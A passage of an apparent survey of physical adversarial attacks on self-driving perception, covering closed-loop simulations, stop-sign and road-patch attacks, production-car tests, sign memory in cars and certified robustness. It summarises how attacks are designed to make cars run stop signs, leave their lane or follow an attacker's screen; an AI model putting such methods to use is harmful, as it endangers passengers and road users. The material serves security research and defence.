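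Admitting only 10 detections per frame would reduce the limit to about 300 tracks and 3,000 comparisons, whatever the camera records. The main advantage of such a cap over a better-trained detector is that it rules out floods, which better training only makes less likely. To turn the number of comparisons into a time, an engineer also needs an upper limit on how long each one takes, which depends on how much memory traffic the neighbours may cause. Guaranteeing a deadline therefore requires limits on the phantoms and on the neighbours' memory traffic, and hardware whose timing engineers can analyze. *TrackFlood* warns that a schedule based on the tracker's running time with ordinary pictures is unsafe, because an attacker can choose pictures that take longer.

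## Closed-loop tests in simulation and on small vehicles

Most of the experiments so far tested models on fixed pictures, so a model's errors could not affect what the camera recorded next. In a closed-loop test, the software's output moves a simulated or real vehicle, and the next picture shows the road from the new position. An error can shrink or grow as it passes through tracking, planning, control and the physics of the car.

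Limiting how fast the steering angle can change can greatly reduce the effect of a brief error. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied openpilot's lane-centring software, which changes the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. If an attack makes the software command a 90-degree turn in a single frame, the angle changes by no more than 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which moves the car 0.3 millimetres sideways at 72 kilometres an hour. But while the steering angle keeps increasing at the same rate, the sideways distance grows roughly with the cube of the time, so 20 wrong frames in a row move the car thousands of times as far as one.

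### Why the car still stopped at altered signs

Researchers had scored the best-known attacks on stop signs frame by frame. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether five of these attacks would make a complete driving system run the stop sign. They printed the altered signs at full size, put them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They used the videos to calculate how often each of four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

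They then simulated a car approaching a sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the measured rate. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and ordinary speed and steering controllers. It made ten runs per attack at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour (40, 48 and 56 kilometres an hour). Wherever it stopped reliably for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for the altered ones, even though the strongest attack succeeded in 71.2 per cent of frames.

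The detection rates by distance explain the result. Each cell gives the share of frames in which the detector found the ordinary sign, then the share in which it found the altered one.

| Distance | YOLOv2, stickers from 2018 | YOLOv3, later attack | YOLOv5, later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% → 58.2% | 100% → 89.9% | 100% → 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% → 90.0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
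| 10–15 m | 71.3% → 76.2% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% → 34.6% | 100% → 87.3% | 100% → 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% → 0.1% | 80.1% → 42.9% | 98.7% → 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% → 0% | 11.8% → 0.6% | 89.4% → 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% → 0% | 6.7% → 0% | 52.3% → 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% | 25.3% → 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The 71.2 per cent success rate is for the stickers against YOLOv2 and is an unweighted average over the nine distance bands. In five of those bands, YOLOv2 never detected the sign, with or without stickers. The same calculation for an ordinary sign would give 66.4 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent success comes from the detector's short range. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

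The attacks on the other two detectors reduced detection, but mostly while the car still had plenty of room to stop. Under hard braking of about 6 metres per second squared, the car needed about 10 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour, 15 metres from 30 and 20 metres from 35. At 30 miles an hour, the tracker must therefore have the sign before the car is 15 metres away. In the band just before that point, YOLOv3 still found the altered sign in 87.3 per cent of frames. With Apollo's settings, a track starts after four detections in a row and disappears after six misses in a row. At that detection rate, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all of six given frames is about four in a million.

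Earlier tests of sign attacks were often run too close to the sign. The 2018 stickers had an outdoor success rate of 63.5 per cent at distances of up to 9 metres, where a car at any of the three speeds should already be braking. Early detections matter even more in some production cars, which store a sign once they have detected it.

The simulation probably favoured the car in one respect, because it deleted detections independently rather than in the long runs that can make a tracker lose a sign.

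The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, the car committed violations in 20 to 50 per cent of runs with the original attack on YOLOv5 at 35 miles an hour, depending on the tracker's settings. Some of these violations might have happened without an attack, because the car then needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLOv5 detected even the ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames.

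Attacks were more effective against pedestrian detection than against stop-sign detection. A published T-shirt pattern, designed without considering braking distance, led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs across three detectors and three speeds. The test did not compare it with an ordinary shirt, but the result is enough reason not to dismiss every attack that researchers have evaluated only frame by frame.

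### Designing an attack for a moving car

Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to improve the sign attacks. A sign of width L at distance D appears

s = f · L / D

pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v while the camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size s is

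F(s) = (η / v) · (D₀ − f · L / s)

The derivative, η · f · L / (v · s²), gives the number of frames at each size. A width of 30 pixels is therefore 16 times as common as a width of 120 pixels. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally, which put too much effort into close views. Wang and colleagues sampled by the formula and used only sizes that occur between the braking distance and the point where the detector first finds an ordinary sign.

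The car now ran the sign in 43 of 60 runs, compared with none before. This is the "around 70%" increase reported in the abstract, measured in percentage points. Sampling by the formula raised the violation rate to only 20 per cent on its own, and restricting the range raised it to 28 per cent. Against YOLOv5 at 35 miles an hour, the new pattern hid the sign in 93.4 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres and in nearly all frames beyond that, and the car ran the sign every time. At a detection rate of 6.6 per cent, the detector would find the sign in all of four given frames about once in 50,000 cases.

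Slower cars were harder to attack. At 25 miles an hour, the pattern has to keep working until the car is about 10 metres from the sign, where the sign looks large and is easy to detect. At that speed, the car ran the sign in four of ten tests with YOLOv3 and, after further changes to the pattern, in one of ten with YOLOv5.

Sato and colleagues designed their attack to account for the car's motion from the start. The attack uses a grey patch on the road that looks like a dirty repair and leaves the real lane lines visible. If the patch steers the car to the left, the next camera frame shows the road from further left, and the patch has to keep working from there.

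Trying every candidate patch on a real road would take far too long, so the researchers started with one ordinary recording of the road and converted each frame to a view from above. Their program inserted the patch into a frame, ran openpilot's lane software on the result and used a simple model of vehicle motion to calculate where the car would go. It then shifted and rotated the next frame to match the calculated motion, and repeated these steps until the recording ended.

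The program could not compute a gradient through the steering controller, so it adjusted the patch to bend the path that the controller tries to follow:

bend = Σ over frames t · Σ over points d ahead of the car · ρₜ′(d)

ρₜ is the planned path in frame t, and ρₜ′(d) is its slope at point d. The sign of the sum determines which way the path bends.

Sato and colleagues tested the patches on 40 recorded drives, with one attack to the left and one to the right on each. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. They compared their patches with a patch optimised on single frames and with a false lane line painted over the same area.

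| Length of the patch | Designed for the moving car | Designed on single frames | False lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The advantage is largest for short patches, which the car passes over quickly. The comparison favours the new design, because the same simplified driving model was used to produce and evaluate the patches. The patches still succeeded in at least 95 per cent of cases when the car was on average a metre away from its predicted position.

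A separate driving simulator then ran openpilot on a road with a 70-metre patch. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all 360 runs, whatever its starting position in the lane. This is strong evidence that the version of openpilot tested is vulnerable, although an attacker would have to lay all 70 metres of the patch without being stopped.

### What happens after the network's mistake

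Other parts of the car can still prevent an accident after a network makes a mistake. Sato and colleagues tested some of these parts on a Toyota Camry with openpilot, at 45 kilometres an hour on a dead-end road. They fed the lane errors from the simulation into the software instead of sticking a patch to the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

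The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same corrupted lane lines as the steering. The Toyota's own collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Its automatic emergency brake never engaged, which the researchers attribute to settings meant to prevent false alarms. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so a real parked car might have triggered the brake.

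Independent information about the route gave better protection. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA driving simulator. The study left the programs' code unchanged and put printed-style patches into the simulated town.

Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, use a network to predict waypoints, which are positions the car should reach in the next few moments. A controller turns these into steering and speed. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, a simple rule overrides them and steers the car towards the target. The third program, Rails, directly predicts the commands sent to the car.

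Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. A GPS target shows where the car should go but not whether it should stop on the way, so the GPS rule did not intervene. Patches designed to steer TCP and NEAT out of their lane changed the networks' waypoints but not the car's path. Even when the researchers replaced the network's aim with a constant left turn, the car stayed in its lane. The steering patch worked on TCP when its rule was switched off. NEAT still followed the bend without its rule, probably because of its controller. In at least 30 per cent of locations in the town, the GPS rule alone made a steering attack on TCP impossible.

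Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network but not the rules around it. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker correct for whatever the victim's software does. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim, and a screen on the back of the attacker's vehicle switches between patterns that each make a network steer by a different amount. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim. If the victim drifts away from the attacker's route, the screen changes to a pattern that steers it back.

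The attacker aims to lead a driverless car to a place they choose without causing an accident that might alert the passengers. In CARLA, this worked on 34 of 39 routes each with TCP and SimLingo, the latter of which is built on a language model that can process images. An attack counted as successful if the car came within 6 metres of the attacker's destination.

| Junctions on the route | Successful diversions, both programs together |
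|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 26 |
| 2 | 23 of 26 |
| 3 | 20 of 26 |

The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after only about three quarters of the pattern changes. A single wrong response could make a fixed patch fail, but an attacker using a screen has many chances to correct one. Most of the failures came from red lights, narrow roads and crashes of the simulation software.

Sun and colleagues also tested a filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image. Successful diversions fell from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14, but in four of the five failed attempts the victim had already completed 98 or 99 per cent of the attacker's route, so the filter would do little to protect a passenger. Heavy rain hindered the attack more because it blurred the pattern on the screen.

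It is unclear why TCP resisted steering patches in one study and followed the screen in the other. Sun and colleagues used a different build of TCP in a newer version of CARLA, and its GPS rule may have worked differently or been absent. Their patterns were always in view and acted mainly at junctions, where the car can go in several directions. A driving program may also tend to follow the vehicle in front. Sun and colleagues report no runs with a blank screen, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from the patterns.

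### End-to-end models with distorted images

An end-to-end model, which computes a driving path directly from sensor data, has no separate tracker to discard an error that appears in one frame. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested how two of these models, TransFuser and InterFuser, drive with distorted camera images. Both also use LiDAR, which the attacks did not alter. The attacker knew nothing about the models.

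One distortion was the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another was a faint digital pattern that makes object detectors report things that are not there. The third was the coloured strips that radio interference produces, which the researchers created with the simulation method of Liao and colleagues. They calculated a driving score:

score = percentage of the route completed × product of the penalties

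Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6 and each red light the car runs by 0.7. A score of 36 for a complete route therefore corresponds to two collisions with vehicles. The table shows the scores when the distortion affected every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame, at 20 frames a second.

| Distortion | TransFuser | InterFuser |
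|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.1 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70 |
| False objects, larger budget | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Coloured strips, severe | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |

Blur had the clearest effect. Blurring fewer than two frames a second cut TransFuser's score by almost two thirds, even though its LiDAR data was undisturbed.

The scores for the strips follow no such pattern. TransFuser drove perfectly when every fourth frame had strips but scored 21.6 when only every eleventh did, and InterFuser did better in some attacked runs than in the one without an attack. All runs used the same 1,130-metre route, seemingly with one run per setting, so the positions of the other cars may have affected the scores as much as the distortion did.

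The score also mixes safety with progress. InterFuser has a safety controller that overrides risky commands, and Sahu and colleagues attribute its smaller losses under attack to this controller. Without an attack, InterFuser drove safely but so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74.2 per cent of the route. With blur in every eleventh frame, it finished the route but got a penalty equal to running one red light, for a similar score of 70. TransFuser scored 0.3 with strips in every frame because it left its lane and got stuck after 3 metres, without a recorded collision.

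End-to-end models thus lose the tracker's protection against brief errors, but designers can still add checks outside the network, such as TCP's GPS rule and InterFuser's safety controller. A check helps only if it relies on information that the attack has not corrupted and covers the action the attacker wants. The GPS rule met both conditions for steering but not for stopping, and the Camry's lane-departure warning failed because it used the same input as the steering. None of these studies ran the same attack on a modular and an end-to-end system in the same scene, so we don't yet know how much protection is lost by switching to an end-to-end design.

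### Tests on small cars

Model cars add real cameras, motors and computers at little risk. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on small robots that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres a second. A network finds the point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller steers towards it. They ran each attack ten times, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack in each run, and measured how far the steering command moved from its normal value.

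| Attack | Mean steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | none |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.27 | 21% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.42 | 69% |
| Steering command replaced | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Frames delayed | 0.07 | 75% |
| Frames dropped | 0.08 | 75% |

Only the projector attack was carried out from outside the car. For all the other attacks, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car's software. Such an attacker could replace the steering command directly and would have little need to fool the network.

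The projected gradient descent attack computed its altered images on the car's own computer, which caused the large drop in frame rate, so it delayed perception as well as misleading it. It started at a random point within a budget of 1 and took ten steps of 0.01 each. The steps could cover at most a tenth of the budget, so most of the change to the image was random noise. This was a weak version of the attack, and plain noise may account for part of the deviation.

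The delayed and dropped frames hardly affected the steering, but these robots are slow. At 1.5 metres a second, a robot that processes 7.5 frames a second instead of 30 moves 20 centimetres between frames. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would move 1.9 metres, so the same delays can be dangerous on a road. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the robots left their lane or hit anything.

Sun and colleagues tested their moving screen on a model car, using a phone mounted on the back of another model car as the screen. The victim car, which ran TCP on a separate server, was supposed to drive straight. In one room, its steering averaged 20.5 degrees to the left while the phone showed a "left" pattern, 13.1 degrees to the right with a "right" pattern, and 1.4 degrees to the right with no pattern. This confirms that the patterns work through a real camera and a real screen, but not that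 they can divert a car from its planned route, because the model car had no junctions to cross and the patterns followed a fixed sequence.

To test only the step from printed patch to steering command, Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed openpilot's own camera in front of them. The software's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the predicted 23.4 degrees, and the effect persisted in 12 lighting conditions. The camera did not move, so the test did not close the loop. Together, this test, the simulation and the Camry runs cover every step from patch to collision, but no real car drove over a full-size patch from start to finish in these tests.

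### How far the simulations can be trusted

An attack may depend on how a simulator renders light and colour. The stopping patch that Wong and colleagues used against TCP failed until they allowed for the colours of CARLA's images. They also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so it never lay in shadow or glare. A real patch would have to work in both. However, an attacker on a real road would adapt the patch to real light, so a failure in CARLA is weak evidence of what is possible outside it.

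*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a closed-loop test platform that generates lifelike camera images to match the simulated traffic. It tests end-to-end models with dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles, not with attacks on perception, and the models' scores dropped sharply. Driving models can evidently fail in difficult traffic even without an attack, so tests of attacks need matching runs without one.

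Some experiments avoid the need for realistic images by inserting errors later in the pipeline. Wang and colleagues deleted detections at rates measured on real signs, and Ma and colleagues added measured delays to the simulated car in their latency attacks. This keeps the error rates realistic, but the errors no longer depend on the scene. A real delay, for example, would change as the car moved relative to the projected light.

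Small numbers of runs limit the conclusions further. If a car makes no violation in ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Likewise, ten collisions in ten runs show only that the collision rate is above 74 per cent. More runs in the same place would narrow these ranges but would not show what happens elsewhere. Wong and colleagues used two locations in one town, and Sahu and colleagues used one route.

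*Off the Rails* (2026) shows how much the choice of scene can matter. Its patch had a 100 per cent success rate against four end-to-end planners on one recorded drive. Across a much larger set of drives, it lowered the score of one of those planners by at most 3.3 per cent. On the single drive, a random pattern also reached 100 per cent on one planner without changing the collision rate, so the measure of success was evidently too easy to meet there.

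Almost all of the software in these tests is open source, because researchers need the code to build the loop and the weights to compute the attack. TCP, NEAT, Rails, TransFuser and InterFuser are research programs that no carmaker sells. openpilot drives cars on public roads, but the patches were designed for a version from December 2019 that found the lane lines and then worked out a path between them. Its current network outputs a path directly. Carmakers' systems may have better detectors, additional sensors or stricter checks on the network's output, but they may have weaknesses that open-source programs lack.

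## Tests on production cars and the record from the road

Researchers who test a production car usually can't read its detector's bounding boxes or confidence scores, so they place an altered sign by the road and watch whether the dashboard shows the right sign or whether the car changes speed. They also don't have the car's network, so they have to develop the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the car.

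### Tape on a speed-limit sign

The best-known early test came from Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, two researchers at the security company McAfee. According to CybersecAsia, they first designed stickers that made a classifier connected to a webcam misread traffic signs. They then tested the stickers against two 2016 Teslas, which read signs with a camera from the supplier Mobileye. The stickers worked almost immediately, so the researchers removed them one at a time until only a strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long remained. The tape extended the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph (56 km/h) sign, and the car read the limit as 85 mph (137 km/h).

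The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the camera misread the taped sign in 25 of 43 tests, or 58 per cent. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 72 per cent. After each misreading, the cruise control adopted the wrong target speed. The car then accelerated until the driver braked at about 80 kilometres an hour, so the tape had a system-level effect. However, the attack worked only if the driver switched on cruise control just after the car had read the sign.

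The final version of the attack depended little on machine learning, since a person could think of changing a 3 to an 8 without it. In another single-car demonstration, in 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used stickers on the road to make a Tesla change lanes. A success on one model of car doesn't show whether the same attack would work on another.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

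Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which is a decoy to keep the tested cars anonymous. They call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

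Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already transferred between research models: the 2018 detector stickers, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack that had also worked on one production car. None of the original teams had released code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks and checked them against the published results. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations across five pairings of car and sign.

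The researchers drove each car past each sign three times, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres away and travelled at 8 kilometres an hour. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it. For a speed limit sign, it meant as the car passed, because the cars display a new limit only then.

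| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, C1 | Stop sign, C2 | Speed limit, C2 to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| 2022 attack | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |

Twenty-eight combinations had no effect in any run. The other two, both against C2's stop-sign recognition, succeeded in all three runs. They were the 2018 stickers prepared on Faster R-CNN and the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack prepared on YOLOv5. Each attack failed on C2 when the researchers prepared it on the other surrogate.

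The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the original rates are mostly per frame and Wang and colleagues' rate is per run. Still, the published transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would work on these cars. The attack with the highest rate never worked, while the one with the lowest defeated C2 all three times.

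With three runs per combination, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More runs would have been difficult, since testing one car already took over two hours and the light changes during the afternoon. The low speed also favoured the cars by giving their software more time to detect each sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 8 kilometres an hour, compared with 3.2 seconds at 56 kilometres an hour.

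Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. They counted all sales of the five brands, including the decoy brand, and assumed that every model of a brand has the same system. Leaving out the decoy alone would reduce the share to between 19 and 30 per cent, depending on which brand it is.

### Signs that stay in memory

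While investigating why most of the attacks failed, the researchers found that three of the cars, C2, C3 and C4, store a sign once they have detected it. They placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. All three cars still treated the sign as present every time. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of losing it, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

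Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the software has n separate chances to detect a sign during the approach, and that the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. Multiplying the n probabilities gives

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

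A fake sign has to be detected only once. The attack fails only if it fails at every chance, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success at each chance (p) | Hiding, n = 5 | Hiding, n = 20 | Faking, n = 5 | Faking, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

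If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign during an approach, a hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds in only about 12 per cent of approaches. A faking attack that works 10 per cent of the time succeeds in about 88 per cent. To hide a sign in nine approaches out of ten, an attacker would need a success rate of 99.5 per cent at each chance. Because of the car's memory, a defense against hiding needs to work only once during the approach, but a defense against faking has to work every time.

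The number of chances depends on the distance d over which the detector can recognise the sign, the car's speed v and the time t the software needs to detect and store it:

n = d / (v · t)

At 56 kilometres an hour and a distance of 30 metres, n is about 19 if t is a tenth of a second and about 2 if t is one second. The experiment shows that one second is enough for the three cars, but not whether a shorter time would also be enough.

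An attack's success rate also varies with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the approach into k bands of equal length, measured the share of successful frames fᵢ in each, and calculated

chance of hiding a sign = f₁^(n/k) · f₂^(n/k) · … · f_k^(n/k)

They applied the formula to the 2018 stickers, using the detector the stickers were designed for. The stickers hid the sign in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but in only 10.0 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The low rate in that range helped reduce the calculated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach to 6.6 per cent, averaged over several speeds and values of t.

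Memory can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded in 87.1 per cent of frames on its target model, about three times the rate of the paper's faking attack. With memory included, the calculated success rates were 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for faking.

The formula behind these figures counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at all, even too late to stop. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour that first detects a stop sign at 6 metres would still run the sign. The formula therefore understates the danger of a hiding attack for a car that brakes for stop signs by itself.

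Memory also can't explain all the attacks' failures on the roof. C1 resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition even though it doesn't store signs, while the only car the attacks defeated, C2, does store them. Other differences between the detectors must matter too, but outsiders can't examine them.

### When the chances are not independent

In practice, successes and failures tend to come in runs, which makes hiding a sign more likely to work and faking one less likely. Suppose the 20 chances fall into four groups of five, and the attack either always works or always fails within each group, so that there are effectively only four chances. A hiding attack with p = 0.9 then succeeds in 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of approaches instead of 12 per cent, while a faking attack with p = 0.1 succeeds in 34 per cent instead of 88 per cent.

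If all 20 chances succeed or fail together, memory makes no difference and both probabilities equal p. If we assume nothing about how the chances are related, the hiding attack could succeed in anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent of approaches, and the faking attack in anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. The calculation therefore explains why frame counts mislead, but it can't reliably predict the result for a particular car.

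The results from C2 suggest that the chances are far from independent. The 2018 stickers had a published transfer rate of 18.9 per cent. If that rate applied independently at just two chances per approach, the stickers would hide the sign in all three runs only about once in 22,000 attempts. C2's detector much more likely has a specific weakness to this pattern, which shows up in every frame and every run. An average over many detectors can't reveal such a weakness, even though a buyer of that car would be exposed to it every day.

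McAfee's tape is a third kind of attack, which changes one sign into another. Its success would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one, a question Wang and colleagues leave to later work. If it does, a correct reading just before the sign is enough to undo the attack; otherwise, the outcome depends on the first reading.

### Fake signs on two commercial systems

Ma, Wang and colleagues (November 2025) reported much greater success with fake signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make pictures that a detector recognizes as traffic signs but most people do not. Such a picture could hang on a billboard or cover the back of a van, so the attacker would not have to touch a real sign.

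They tested the pictures on cars from two leading brands, which they do not name. One type of picture imitated a 5 km/h speed-limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the pictures either in front of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario. After every run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a stored sign would not count twice. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, and the fake sign appeared in 97 per cent of runs.

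Memory probably explains part of the gap between 6.67 and 97 per cent, since one study hid signs and the other faked them. But the new pictures also transferred better between models. In outdoor tests on research detectors, the fake stop sign worked in 64 to 100 per cent of frames on models not used to prepare it. The two studies also used different cars, and neither tested both kinds of attack on the same car.

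The display shows what the car recognised but not how it would react. Ma and colleagues tested the reaction only in simulation, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of older attacks never made it stop. In their comparison, the detector recognised the older fake sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision.

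The pictures are also somewhat conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought there was a real sign in the picture, and 41 per cent thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. These results are better than those for most older patterns, but a majority still found the pictures odd.

Defenses that look for suspicious patches did not reliably distinguish the pictures from real signs. One cut the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of genuine signs. Another preserved 97 per cent of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83 per cent of the time.

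### How manufacturers responded

McAfee reported its findings to Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019, several months before publishing. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Owners could not upgrade to newer hardware, so the weakness would remain for as long as the cars were in use. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer cameras handled such signs, and McAfee's limited tests on a 2020 car with the latest camera supported this.

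Mobileye also disputed that the tape was an attack, arguing that a person might read the altered sign as 85 too. CybersecAsia reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, but they could have read it as the original number or as 85. None of the news reports mentions a test with drivers, which would have shown how people read the sign. Even a driver who read 85 would probably doubt such a limit on an ordinary road, whereas the cruise control accepted it.

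Mobileye said that the camera was designed to assist a human driver, and that autonomous cars would also use maps and other data (quoted in Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). A map could expose a false speed limit. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 leading brands with sign recognition for evidence that the cars use maps. For 12 of the brands, including all those they tested, they found references only to the camera. This is weak evidence that the cars don't use maps, because manuals may omit such details.

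Wang and colleagues told all four manufacturers about their results and agreed not to reveal which car was which. Keeping this secret protects the companies and makes it harder for an attacker to pick a target. But the owner of a C2 can't find out from the study that the car may miss an altered stop sign, and other researchers can't check whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

### Interference and accidents in traffic

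The attackers in all these tests were researchers. News reports describe other people interfering with driverless cars, but by much simpler methods. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who blocks Waymo's driverless taxis with his own car, puts traffic cones around them and throws eggs at them. Police attribute about 30 such incidents since September 2026 to him, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf). The district attorney's office did not press charges, because it found no damage and so did not believe he had committed a crime.

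The taxi recognises the cones correctly and stops because its software treats them as marking a closed area, so they are not adversarial examples. Tangermann also mentions protesters who used cones to obstruct the cars' cameras, which comes closer to an attack on perception because it deprives the software of its input. Stopping a driverless car evidently does not require a projector, a laser or a surrogate model. However, cones do not help an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian or a stop sign from a car that keeps driving.

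Driverless cars also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its taxis to update their software because the cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs the traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that one taxi had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. These incidents show that the software can fail in unusual scenes, but they are not evidence of attacks.

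An attack can be hard to tell from an accident. A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign could be sabotage, a prank or a careless repair, and the car's data would look the same in each case. Investigators would need the sign or good pictures of it, and some reason to suspect that the car had misread it. An attentive driver using driver assistance may correct the error within seconds and never report it.

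A lack of reported attacks would therefore put only a loose limit on how common they are. Stumpf notes that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. If the company had looked for attacks on perception throughout that distance, would have noticed every one, and found none, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that there was less than one attack per 90 million miles. If it would have noticed only one in ten, the limit would be one per 9 million miles. At the fleet's current 4 million miles a week, that would allow an unnoticed attack about every two weeks.

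Even a reliable count of past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers respond to opportunity. In 2020, Povolny told Beene that attacks like McAfee's were "quite improbable" outside research until truly autonomous vehicles arrived. There were few such vehicles then, and drivers could correct most errors in the others. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so attackers have more targets with no driver to step in.

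## Mathematical guarantees and what they cover

Unlike an experiment or a record from the road, a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet. Certified robustness for an image x means a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

where f is the model and S(x) is again the set of images that the attacker could produce. The proof does not show that f(x) is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Worst-case accuracy can't be lower than this share.

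### Bounds through the network

One way to find a proof is to replace each pixel's value with a range and calculate how far the ranges can spread from layer to layer. For a layer z = Wx + b, interval bound propagation uses

z_low = W⁺ · x_low + W⁻ · x_high + b

z_high = W⁺ · x_high + W⁻ · x_low + b

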